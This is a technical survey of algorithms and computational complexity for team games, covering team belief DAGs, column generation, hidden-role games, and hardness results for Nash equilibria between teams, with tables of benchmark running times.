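Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions*, avoided this growth with a linear program. They describe a joint plan by a list of zeros and ones that records which positions it allows. They divide the positions into overlapping groups and give a probability to every pattern that can occur within a group. In the signalling game, the group around the first member's choice has four patterns. The group for signal L has seven, because the plan may never send L, or may send it for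 both bits, only for 0 or only for 1, with two possible guesses in each of these three cases. Neighbouring groups must assign the same probabilities to whatever they share. Because the groups form a tree, a general theorem guarantees that any probabilities meeting these conditions come from some distribution over joint plans.

Both constructions use public states, which are groups of positions at the same depth connected directly or indirectly by links. The groups are formed from all positions at that depth, including those the team's strategy has already excluded, so the coordinator may treat positions as indistinguishable when they no longer are. For example, suppose links join six positions in a chain, C–D–E–F–G–H, and the team chose earlier between reaching C, E and G and reaching D, F and H. If it chose C, E and G, no links remain between the possible positions. The coordinator then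 has three separate beliefs with two prescriptions each if it uses public observations, but a single belief with 2³ = 8 prescriptions if it uses public states. With 20 remaining positions, public states would give about a million prescriptions instead of 40.

In this example, a preprocessing step called inflation removes the problem by splitting an information set in two if no single plan can reach both parts. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a family of games in which inflation changes nothing and the difference remains. For one of these games, public observations gave about 1,000 arrows, compared with 30 million for public states. They also proved that using public observations instead of public states can enlarge the DAG by at most a factor of twice the size of the largest belief. On the games that researchers usually test, they found that this choice makes almost no difference, and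 the gain over the converted tree comes from merging copies.

### How large the DAG can get

Let k be the largest number of different information sets in any public state, counting the most recent information set of every team member at each position in that state. If all the members always know the same things, k is 1. In poker, the betting is public and only the hands are private, so k is at most the number of partners times the number of possible hands. For two partners in Texas hold'em, k could be as large as 2 × 1,326 = 2,652.

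A plan's effect within a public state depends only on what it does at these k information sets. It either never reaches a given one or takes one of at most b actions there. That gives at most (b + 1)ᵏ combinations, and the whole DAG has at most

|H| · (b + 1)^(k+1)

arrows, where |H| is the number of nodes in the original tree. In the signalling game, the public state after signal L has three such information sets: the first member's two and the second member's one. The formula allows 3³ = 27 combinations, but the DAG has only six pairs of a belief and a prescription there.

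The comparable bound for the converted tree also has the game's depth in the exponent. In a Leduc game with five ranks, the original tree has 98,606 nodes, the converted tree in the 2026 version of the construction has 1.8 billion nodes, and the team's DAG has 3.5 million edges.

Zhang and Sandholm gave a different bound, in which the exponent is the number of positions in a public state that can remain possible under one plan. This number is 1 if every move by chance or the opponents is visible either to all team members or to none. An algorithm can therefore solve such games, which include Goofspiel, in polynomial time, even if members do not see each other's moves.

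Carminati and colleagues showed that a better method is unlikely to remove b from the bound in general. In their game, chance picks two numbers between 1 and k and shows one to each of two partners, who each name a node of a graph. To win, they must name the same node if their numbers are equal, and two nodes joined by an edge otherwise. The partners can always win if and only if the graph has k nodes that are all joined to one another. An algorithm whose running time was some function of k times a polynomial would find such groups faster than most researchers think possible. But when all players remember exactly which actions they took and when, splitting each choice into a series of two-way choices replaces b + 1 with 3 and makes the tree slightly larger.

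### Against column generation

The bound predicts fairly well when the DAG method outperforms column generation. The experiments below compare a CFR variant run on the DAG with the two-sided column generation described earlier, in games where two players collude against a third. The table shows the time each method took to reach an approximate equilibrium with an error of at most one ten-thousandth of the payoff range, with a limit of six hours and 60 gigabytes of memory. The times exclude column generation's set-up, which took at most seven seconds.

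| Game | Leaves | k | Arrows in the team's DAG | DAG, build + solve | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 bet | 6,477 | 6 | 49,005 | 0.5 s + 0.05 s | 46 s |
| Leduc, 5 ranks, 1 bet | 51,215 | 10 | 3.5 million | 16 s + 5 s | 28 min |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 5 bets | 775,148 | 4 | 4.2 million | 18 s + 25 s | over 6 h |
| Liar's dice, 4-sided dice | 262,080 | 8 | 13.7 million | 63 s + 88 s | 3 h 19 min |
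| Kuhn, 8 cards | 4,368 | 16 | 15.6 million | 66 s + 32 s | 0.3 s |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 17,160 | 24 | out of memory | – | 1.4 s |

The Leduc game with 775,148 leaves is the largest in the table, but it has only two ranks, so each partner has two possible private cards and the factor 3ᵏ is only 81. The game is big because of its long betting sequences, which are public, and the DAG grows only in proportion to them. The game is very difficult for column generation because the integer program must repeatedly find a good joint plan across the team's 99,168 information sets.

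In Kuhn poker, by contrast, the betting is short, but with 12 cards k is 24, and 3²⁴ is about 280 billion. The number of arrows grew about fiftyfold with each step from four cards to six to eight. If that continued, 12 cards would require about 30 billion arrows. Column generation does not need to represent all those possibilities, because some optimal strategy uses at most 97 plans, one for each of the adversary's sequences, and the integer programs for finding them are small.

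The linear program of Zhang and Sandholm has the same strengths and weaknesses as the DAG but was slower, taking 2 minutes 26 seconds on the largest Leduc game. The converted tree was slower still. On the smallest Leduc game in the table, Carminati and colleagues needed about three minutes to reach an exploitability of 0.021, while CFR on the DAG got below 0.001 in 0.02 seconds. Code quality explains part of this difference, since the tree was only 34 times larger than the DAGs.

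Zhang and Sandholm also reported the first experiments in which both teams had more than one member. With the DAG, a game of liar's dice between two teams of three took 11 seconds to build and four seconds to solve. The column-generation code handled only three players, so there is no comparison for such games.

### Two teams are harder than one

Zhang and colleagues also worked out the exact complexity of deciding whether a team can guarantee a given payoff in a game tree under each of the two solution concepts. The problem allows a tiny error because the probabilities can be irrational.

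| | Team against a single player | Team against team |
|---|---|---|
| TMECor | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| TME | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

Against a single opponent with perfect recall, both problems are in NP because a good team strategy has a short description and can be checked in polynomial time by computing the opponent's best response. For a TMECor, the description is a list of joint plans with their probabilities, and for a TME it is a probability for each action. If the opponent is also a team, computing its best response is NP-hard.

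Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a hypothetical subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. Σ₂ᴾ is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that such an algorithm can check. Δ₂ᴾ contains NP and is contained in Σ₂ᴾ, and most researchers believe that all three classes are different.

Computing a TMECor between two teams is in Δ₂ᴾ because the set of correlated strategies is convex. The ellipsoid method can search this set in a polynomial number of steps, using the subroutine at each step to find a best response for one of the teams. The problem is also among the hardest in Δ₂ᴾ. The proof reduces from a problem about a formula's last satisfying assignment in alphabetical order, with false before true. The subroutine can find this assignment one variable at a time. It checks whether some satisfying assignment makes the first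 variable true, fixes that variable accordingly, and moves on to the next, so each check depends on the previous answers.

In the corresponding game, each team answers questions about the variables. A team receives a large penalty for contradictory answers or violated clauses, and a reward for each "true" answer, with larger rewards for earlier variables. Both teams do best by answering according to the last satisfying assignment. The first team receives a small extra penalty if it makes the final variable false, so the value of the game is 0 exactly when that variable is true in the assignment.

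When teammates randomize independently, the problem is no longer convex, and the TME is harder to compute. The hardness proof starts from a problem with two groups of variables, X and Y, which asks whether some choice of X makes a formula true for every choice of Y. The three members of one team answer for X, and the three members of the other answer for Y. Chance sometimes asks two teammates about the same variable, and they receive a large penalty if their answers differ. Teammates who randomize independently would sometimes give different answers, so the first team has to settle on a single choice of X. The other team can then respond with the worst possible Y. With a shared random draw, the first team could vary X while keeping its members' answers consistent, and this reduction would no longer work.

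The original proofs used teams whose size grew with the formula. In 2026, Carminati and colleagues proved that both two-team problems remain just as hard with a fixed number of players and no chance moves. Their result for the TMECor needs only four players on each team.

### Poker-sized games, hidden roles and other extensions

Subgame solving, which Libratus used to refine its strategy during play, also applies to teams in principle, because the conversion produces a two-player game. Carminati and colleagues noted in 2022 that the subgame is exponentially larger than the corresponding part of the original game. In Texas hold'em, a single choice between folding and calling has 2¹³²⁶ prescriptions, one for each way of dividing the possible hands. Later that year, Brian Hu Zhang, Luca Carminati and colleagues presented a method that uses column generation to refine a team's strategy during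 play without building the whole DAG. The 2026 paper still lists abstraction, pruning and subgame solving designed for the converted games as future work.

Other researchers have tried to make the converted game smaller. *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) is motivated by the number of prescriptions, which is eight for three cards and two actions, and proposes a structure that branches on the team members' private information first. However, no conversion can keep the game small in every case unless P = NP.

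In 2022, Zhang and colleagues used a similar DAG outside zero-sum games, to find the best correlated equilibrium when players have separate interests. A mediator takes the coordinator's role. Their bounds are weaker than those for teams. In games without chance moves, the exponent in Zhang and Sandholm's bound would be 1, but finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard even with three players.

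A coordinator must know who is on the team, but in games such as Mafia and Avalon, chance assigns players to teams in secret, and players have to work out who their partners are. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) splits each player into two "personalities", one for each team the player might belong to. Each team then consists of a known set of personalities, even though nobody can see which ones are in play, so the solution concepts for team games can be adapted.

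The right equilibrium also depends on how the players can communicate. *Hidden-Role Games* treats private messages separately from public messages and silence. With private messages, the players can use cryptographic protocols to simulate a trusted mediator, so no player has to be trusted with everyone's information. The paper also defines the "price of hidden roles" as how much a team loses because its members do not know who their teammates are, and it computes optimal play in versions of Avalon.

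## The complexity of Nash equilibrium in team games, settled between 2023 and 2026

A coordinator can replace the team members only if they share a secret random draw. Without one, the most they can guarantee is the team maxmin equilibrium, which is NP-hard even to approximate closely. Players who adjust their strategies independently may not reach it, because they stop at any Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching alone, even if it is bad for the team. In the matching game, two of the three equilibria give the team a payoff of zero, and both can be found without computation. Whether some Nash equilibrium is easy to find in every team game remained open until 2023 for a team facing a single adversary and until 2026 for two teams.

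### From a flat point to an equilibrium

Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, settled the case of one adversary. Write U(x, y) for the team's expected loss when its members play x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the adversary plays y, and let φ(x) be the loss against the adversary's best response to x. A team maxmin profile is a global minimum of φ. It is hard to find because U multiplies the members' probabilities together, so φ can have many local minima. But any point where φ has no downhill direction is part of a Nash equilibrium, and gradient descent can reach such a point.

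Suppose the members play x* and each moves a small fraction t of the way toward an alternative strategy xᵢ. Against an adversary action b, the team's loss changes by t times the sum of the changes that each member would cause by switching alone, plus terms of order t² for members who switch together. If φ has no downhill direction at x*, then for every choice of alternatives some action b keeps this sum from falling:

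U(x₁, x*₋₁, b) + … + U(xₙ, x*₋ₙ, b) ≥ n · φ(x*)

Here x*₋ᵢ means that everyone except member i follows x*. The left side is linear in the alternatives and, if the adversary mixes, linear in the mixture. The minimax theorem therefore applies, and a single mixture y works against all alternatives at once. A linear program finds it:

maximize z₁ + … + zₙ subject to zᵢ ≤ U(a, x*₋ᵢ, y) for every member i and every action a of that member, where y is a probability distribution

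At the optimum, zᵢ is the smallest loss member i can achieve alone against y. It cannot exceed the current loss U(x*, y), which in turn cannot exceed φ(x*). The zᵢ sum to at least n · φ(x*), so each zᵢ and U(x*, y) must equal φ(x*). Therefore no member can lower the loss alone, and the adversary is playing a best response. If φ is only nearly flat at x*, the same equalities hold up to a small error.

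The earlier theorem of von Stengel and Koller applied only when starting from the best profile. In the matching game, the best profile is a flat point, but so are some worse profiles. If both members always pick 0, the program returns "always pick 1" for the adversary, which gives one of the equilibria where the team gets nothing. If both members mix evenly, the program returns an even mixture, and the team gets 1/4.

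### Why the descent takes about 1/ε⁴ steps

In each step of the algorithm, the adversary plays a best response to the current x. Every team member then takes a gradient step of size η against that response and moves to the nearest probability distribution. Solving the program above gives y, and the algorithm stops when x and y form an ε-approximate equilibrium.

In the matching game, the equilibrium that the algorithm finds depends on where it starts. Suppose both members pick 1 with probability s, below 1/2. The adversary picks 1, and a step with η = 0.01 multiplies s by 1.005. Against the program's y, neither member can gain by deviating, while the adversary could gain s(1 − 2s). With ε = 0.01, members who start at s = 0.1 need about 320 steps to reach s = 0.49, where the team gets almost 1/4. Members who start at s = 0.01 stop immediately with a payoff of about 0.01.

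To bound the number of steps we need a quantity that falls every time. The loss φ will not do, because it has kinks where the adversary's best response changes, and a step across a kink can raise it. Anagnostides and colleagues use a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope:

g(x) = min over x′ of φ(x′) + ℓ · ‖x − x′‖²

The constant ℓ limits how fast the gradient of U changes. The penalty is strong enough to make the minimized function strictly convex, so it has a single minimizer x̂. The distance d from x to x̂ is zero exactly when φ has no downhill direction at x, and the linear program succeeds once d is below cε, where 1/c is polynomial in the size of the game.

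Let x⁺ be the point after the next step. Since x̂ is one of the candidates in the definition of g(x⁺),

g(x⁺) ≤ φ(x̂) + ℓ · ‖x̂ − x⁺‖²

Because the penalized function curves upward, the gradient at x has a component of at least ℓd² (after multiplying by d) pointing away from x̂. If no gradient is longer than L, a step of size η therefore changes the squared distance to x̂ by at most −2ηℓd² + η²L². This gives

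g(x⁺) ≤ g(x) − 2ηℓ²d² + η²ℓL²

Until the algorithm stops, d is at least cε. With η = c²ε²ℓ/L², each step lowers g by at least c⁴ε⁴ℓ³/L². If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so does g, and the algorithm stops after at most L²/(c⁴ℓ³ε⁴) steps. All the constants are polynomial in the size of the game, so the running time is polynomial in that size and in 1/ε. No such algorithm exists for the team maxmin equilibrium unless P = NP, although that equilibrium concerns the same function φ.

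The bound is less useful when ε has many digits, because 1/ε⁴ is then exponentially large. But the argument still places the problem in CLS, the intersection of PLS and PPAD. The problem is in PLS because a program can compute g accurately in polynomial time, and every step lowers g until the process reaches an equilibrium. It is in PPAD because finding a Nash equilibrium always is. For teams with many members, the payoff table would be exponentially large, so the theorem assumes a shorter description from which a program can compute expected payoffs quickly.

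### Hardness with many members, then with two

In 2021, Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete in large games where all players have the same payoff. Adding an adversary with only one action turns such a game into an adversarial team game, so finding an equilibrium in adversarial team games is CLS-hard, which matches the 2023 proof that the problem is in CLS.

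In Babichenko and Rubinstein's hardness proof, payoffs depend on the choices of five players at a time. In September 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that payoffs between pairs of players are enough for CLS-hardness, even if each player has two actions. They start from the CLS-complete problem of finding a flat point of a quadratic function over a box. A payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so it cannot contain the function's squared terms. They replace z² with a product xy, where the probabilities x and y of two players serve as copies of z, and add control players to handle copies that disagree. If some control player randomizes, equilibrium forces every pair of copies to agree, and the copies give a flat point. If none does, the control players' choices form a local minimum of a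 separate discrete search problem, which also yields a flat point.

When a team of two has an ordinary payoff table and no adversary, the best cell of the table is an equilibrium and is easy to find, so any difficulty must come from the adversary. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding a Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete for two team members against one adversary.

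The reduction starts from a result of Abheek Ghosh and Alexandros Hollender, who showed that in a two-player game with a common, symmetric payoff matrix, finding an equilibrium in which both players use the same mixture is CLS-complete. Suppose two players each choose one of two doors and do better if they choose different ones. "Left, right" and "right, left" are both equilibria, but the only equilibrium with identical strategies is for both players to mix evenly. In general, finding an equilibrium with identical strategies amounts to finding a stationary point of xᵀAx over the mixtures x, where A is the payoff matrix.

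The adversary's job is to keep the two members' strategies the same. Let A be the matrix of their common losses, with all entries at most −1, and let M be the largest absolute value in it. If the members play x and y over n actions, and the adversary plays z over 2n + 1 actions, the team loses

xᵀAy + (M/ε) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − zₙ₊ᵢ)(xᵢ − yᵢ) + M · z₂ₙ₊₁

Each of the first 2n actions is a very high-stakes bet that a specified member plays action i more often than the other. The last action always earns M. The proof starts from an ε²-approximate equilibrium and has three steps.

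1. The members' probabilities differ by at most 2ε for every action. If they differed by more, the adversary could win more than 2M by betting, and either member could ruin the bets by copying the other.
2. The adversary plays each bet with probability at most 9ε. A bet on action i is worth making only if the members' probabilities for i differ noticeably, and then the member who plays i more often would gain by moving the excess elsewhere.
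3. A rare bet at stakes of 1/ε can still influence a member. But whatever pushes one member toward an action pushes the other away from it equally hard, so the two effects cancel when we add the members' equilibrium conditions. What remains is the condition for an equilibrium of A with identical strategies, up to an error of order nMε.

In the example with doors, the members gain 1 from choosing different doors, so they would like to choose "left, right". But at ε = 0.01 the adversary would then win bets at stakes of 200, so they have to mix evenly instead.

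The hardness applies only when ε is exponentially small, since the descent algorithm handles larger errors. An exact equilibrium may be irrational. The 2025 paper gives a game with two members, one adversary, two actions each and simple decimal payoffs, in whose only equilibrium one member chooses the second action with probability (9√3 − 11)/600, about 0.0076. This game's payoffs depend on all three players together. When payoffs are sums over pairs of players, as in the hardness proof, some equilibrium is always rational. The complexity of finding a point close to an exact equilibrium, rather than one where nobody gains much by switching, is still open. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish games whose approximate equilibria all lie close together from games that have two far apart.

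### The descent algorithm in practice

*Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) reports the first experiments with this kind of algorithm and extends it to several adversaries who act independently, such as poachers in the same reserve. Each adversary's payoff depends on the team's actions and its own, and the team's loss is the sum of the adversaries' payoffs.

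A single player who controlled all the adversaries would choose each one's best response separately. The team's loss depends only on how often each adversary plays each action, so the linear program needs one distribution per adversary instead of one over all combinations of their actions. For six adversaries with six actions each, that is 36 variables instead of 46,656. The number of steps is still at most a polynomial divided by ε⁴.

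They compared the algorithm with two general solvers, an approximate one called iterated polymatrix approximation (IPA) and an exact one based on Robert Wilson's method. The table gives each solver's average time over the games it solved within the 30-minute limit, out of ten random games of each size. The descent algorithm solved all of them.

| Team members, adversaries, actions | IPA | Wilson | Descent, ε = 0.001 | Descent, ε = 0.0001 |
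|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 6 | 0.001 s | 452 s (5 solved) | 7 s | 78 s |
| 2, 3, 6 | 0.2 s (8 solved) | none solved | 13 s | 176 s |
| 2, 6, 4 | 24 s (1 solved) | none solved | 6 s | 57 s |
| 2, 6, 6 | none solved | none solved | 15 s | 172 s |

With one adversary, IPA was about 5,000 times faster than descent and more accurate, with errors around 10⁻⁷. It fails on larger games because it writes out the full payoff table. For three team members and six adversaries with six actions each, that table takes about a gigabyte, while the description that descent uses takes 52 kilobytes.

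The worst-case bound is very loose for these games. Reducing ε tenfold multiplies the bound by 10,000, but with four members and one adversary the average number of steps rose only sevenfold, from about 5,600 to 39,000. Adding adversaries reduced the number of steps, to about 1,300 with nine adversaries at ε = 0.001. Maddila and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradient adds up over the adversaries, which makes each step effectively longer. All the games had random payoffs, which may make them easier than the games in the hardness proofs.

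### Team games over many states

The descent algorithm also works when play moves between states, as in Shapley's stochastic games, whereas value iteration fails for teams. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in stationary strategies. Its running time is polynomial in the number of states, the total number of actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

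Each team member adjusts their own strategy by a gradient step, and the adversary then plays a best response. Finding that response is a one-player decision problem because the team's strategy is fixed. After enough rounds, a linear program computes the adversary's final strategy. The members don't need to communicate, and the running time depends on the sum of the members' action counts. For ten members with two actions per state, that sum is 20, while a single player controlling the whole team would have 1,024 joint actions per state.

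The difficult part of the proof is again showing that a flat point extends to an equilibrium. In a matrix game, a change in one member's strategy has a linear effect. Here, a member who changes strategy in one state also changes how often play visits the others, so the optimization problem behind the adversary's strategy has nonconvex constraints. In a linear program, duality always gives the adversary's probabilities, but a nonconvex program may not have the dual variables needed to find them. Kalogiannis and colleagues show that this program satisfies a technical condition that guarantees these variables exist, then use the structure of the game to turn them into a strategy for the adversary.

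### Why a second adversary changes the problem

All these results rely on the team's loss being linear in the adversary's strategy. If two adversaries randomize separately and their choices interact, the loss contains products of their probabilities. A linear program could still find a good distribution over their joint actions, but the adversaries could not play it without a shared random draw. This problem does not arise in Maddila and colleagues' setting because no adversary affects another's payoff.

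The 2023 paper conjectured that finding an equilibrium between two large teams is PPAD-complete and left even 2 vs. 2 open. The 2025 paper gave a partial answer. Take any two-player general-sum game in which the players have interchangeable roles, with payoff matrix R, and split R into a symmetric part A = (R + Rᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part C = (R − Rᵀ)/2. One side chooses x to minimize, and the other chooses y to maximize,

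f(x, y) = ½yᵀAy − ½xᵀAx + yᵀCx

When x = y, each side wants to move in the direction Ax + Cx = Rx, as in the original game. A flat point with x = y is therefore a Nash equilibrium of R, and finding one is PPAD-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues extended this hardness result to games between two teams of three by adding the bets from the 2 vs. 1 construction. They also proved that, for min-max problems, it is NP-hard to decide whether a flat point exists with x clearly different from y. But the two proofs use different functions, so the complexity of finding an arbitrary flat point remained open.

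The hardness of finding points with x = y already rules out many learning methods. If both sides start from the same strategy and update simultaneously by the same deterministic rule, their strategies stay identical, so they can converge only to a point with x = y. Unless P = PPAD, no such rule reaches an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time in every game. This applies to simultaneous gradient, extragradient and optimistic methods, but not to methods in which the sides take turns.

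### The proof for two against two

The June 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues removes the restriction to x = y. It builds on a reduction that Martino Bernasconi and Matteo Castiglioni found for general min-max problems. Given any problem in PPAD, the proof constructs two puzzles such that solving either one solves the original problem. It then constructs a game in which every approximate equilibrium solves at least one of the puzzles.

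PureCircuit is the problem of assigning 0, 1 or "undefined" to each node of a circuit, which may contain loops, so that every gate's rule holds. A NOR gate must output 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate copies a 0 or 1 to both of its outputs, and if its input is undefined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Suppose a PURIFY gate sends node u to v and w, and a NOR gate sends v and w back to u. Neither u = 0 nor u = 1 is consistent, so u must be undefined. Then one of v and w must be 0 and the other undefined. PureCircuit is PPAD-complete.

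The input to the other problem, LinVI, is a matrix D and a vector c, and the task is to find a vector z of n numbers between 0 and 1. Each zᵢ must nearly minimize zᵢ · (Dz + c)ᵢ when (Dz + c)ᵢ is held fixed. This problem is PPAD-hard even when a constant error is allowed.

In the game, each circuit node q has a list x_q, set by the minimizing side, and a list y_q, set by the maximizing side. Each list consists of many blocks of n numbers. The squared distance V_q between the lists represents the node's value. If V_q is at most 3n, the value is 0, and if V_q is clearly above 3n, the value is 1. The construction uses three gadgets.

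- **COPY.** A payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so it cannot contain a squared distance. Each side therefore keeps a second copy of its list, and an opponent can bet at high stakes on any place where the two copies differ. At equilibrium they nearly agree, and the sum of the products (x − y)(x′ − y′) approximates the squared distance.
- **NOR.** A maximizing player has three actions. Two of them test the inputs u and v, paying a large multiple of V_u − 3n − ½ and V_v − 3n − ½. The third switches on the output node. If either input is 1, a test pays well and the player almost never uses the third action. If both are 0, the tests lose money and the player almost always does.
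- **PURIFY.** Two maximizing players test the same input, one with the threshold 3n + ¼ and the other with 3n + ¾, and each controls one output. The distance cannot be close to both thresholds, so at least one player has a clear choice.

The construction uses LinVI when a node is switched on. In most blocks, the rest of the payoff gives one side an incentive to close any gap between x and y, so the lists agree. The strength of this incentive isn't known in advance because it depends on how the other gates use the node. The construction therefore gives each block a slightly different offset, so that some offsets nearly cancel the incentive whatever its strength.

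If the node is off, the lists x and y can differ substantially in at most two blocks, which keeps V_q at or below 3n. If it is on, an extra term built from D and c dominates in the nearly cancelled blocks, which number on the order of n⁶. If x and y agree in any of these blocks, the numbers they share there solve LinVI. If they agree in none, their differences add up to far more than the threshold, and the node correctly represents 1. Every approximate equilibrium therefore solves LinVI or gives consistent values for the circuit.

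### From cubic payoffs to four players

The gates multiply a tester's probability by numbers from both copies of y, and all three belong to the maximizing side. A team of two can represent products of only two of its own variables. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore eliminate the triple products, using the fact that cubes of sums can express them. For example,

6abc = (a + b + c)³ − (a + b)³ − (a + c)³ − (b + c)³ + a³ + b³ + c³

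The proof then replaces each cube t³ with tangent lines. The tangent at a point p has the value 3p²t − 2p³, and for t between 0 and 1 the highest tangent is close to t³. An extra player chooses p, and the payoff is then a product of that player's probabilities and t. With tangents at every multiple of 0.1, the highest one at t = 0.47 is the tangent at p = 0.5, which gives 0.1025, while t³ is 0.1038. Equilibrium depends on slopes, which match less well (0.75 for the tangent and 0.66 for the cube), so the proof needs a much finer grid. A polynomial number of tangents is enough because the required precision is only polynomially small.

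The resulting game has many players but only pairwise payoffs. In the last step, two players on each side represent all the original players. Each representative picks an original player and an action for that player. Another COPY gadget makes teammates represent the same strategies. A device that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou used for general-sum games makes each representative divide their probability almost evenly among the original players.

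Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium in 2 vs. 2 games is PPAD-complete, even when ε shrinks only like a power of 1/n. Unless P = PPAD, no algorithm for these games can run in time polynomial in 1/ε, whereas the descent algorithm does so against a single adversary. The problem is equally hard for many-player team games with pairwise payoffs. Yang Cai and Daskalakis had proved in 2011 that these pairwise games are PPAD-hard with three groups of players, where players cooperate within groups and compete across them. The new proof shows that two groups are enough.

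An equilibrium between teams is also a flat point of a min-max problem, in which one side minimizes a function and the other maximizes it. Training a machine-learning model against an attacker is one such problem. In 2021, Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved that finding flat points is PPAD-hard if each side's permitted choices depend on the other's. Bernasconi and Castiglioni removed that condition. The new result shows that the problem stays hard for quadratic functions without squared terms. Bernasconi, Castiglioni, Celli and Hollender independently proved hardness for quadratic functions at about the same time. Finding a flat point is much easier when there is only a minimizing side, since gradient descent does so in time polynomial in 1/ε.

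In 2023, Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis showed that several natural learning methods fail to converge even in 2 vs. 2 games. The hardness result helps explain why nobody found a simple fix, since a method that converged quickly in every such game would imply P = PPAD. The result does not show which games are difficult, and a particular method may still work well in many of them.

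### Constant precision and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In June 2026, researchers still did not know whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for a fixed error, such as 0.01. For any fixed number of players, the search through short lists of actions described earlier takes about n^(log n) steps. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that polynomial time is impossible for two-player general-sum games, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. Nobody had extended this to team games with a constant number of players. The 2025 paper proves a similar bound for min-max problems, but only for flat points with x = y.

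These bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, under which the path problem behind that class takes 2ⁿ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. In October 2026, Anthropic's algorithm refuted the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving a logical formula with n variables takes 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The refutation does not contradict the PPAD version, so Rubinstein's bound and the one for min-max problems are still supported. The NP-, CLS- and PPAD-completeness results do not depend on either hypothesis.

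Some other lower bounds lost the assumption they relied on. In 2015, Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein used the ordinary exponential time hypothesis to argue that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff takes about n^(log n) steps. Their reduction is still correct, but the lower bound now needs a weaker assumption that allows logarithmic savings in the exponent.

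The refutation also affects two results from earlier sections, one about adversaries with few actions and the other about the size of the team belief DAG. Both rely on the difficulty of finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph. The ordinary hypothesis implied that the exponent in the running time of any algorithm for this problem must grow in proportion to k. It is still plausible that the exponent must grow with k, but this is now a separate assumption.

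The two hypotheses are related, because a formula of about the same size as the circuits can express the path problem. An algorithm that solved formulas in about 2^(n^0.9) steps would therefore refute the PPAD version as well.
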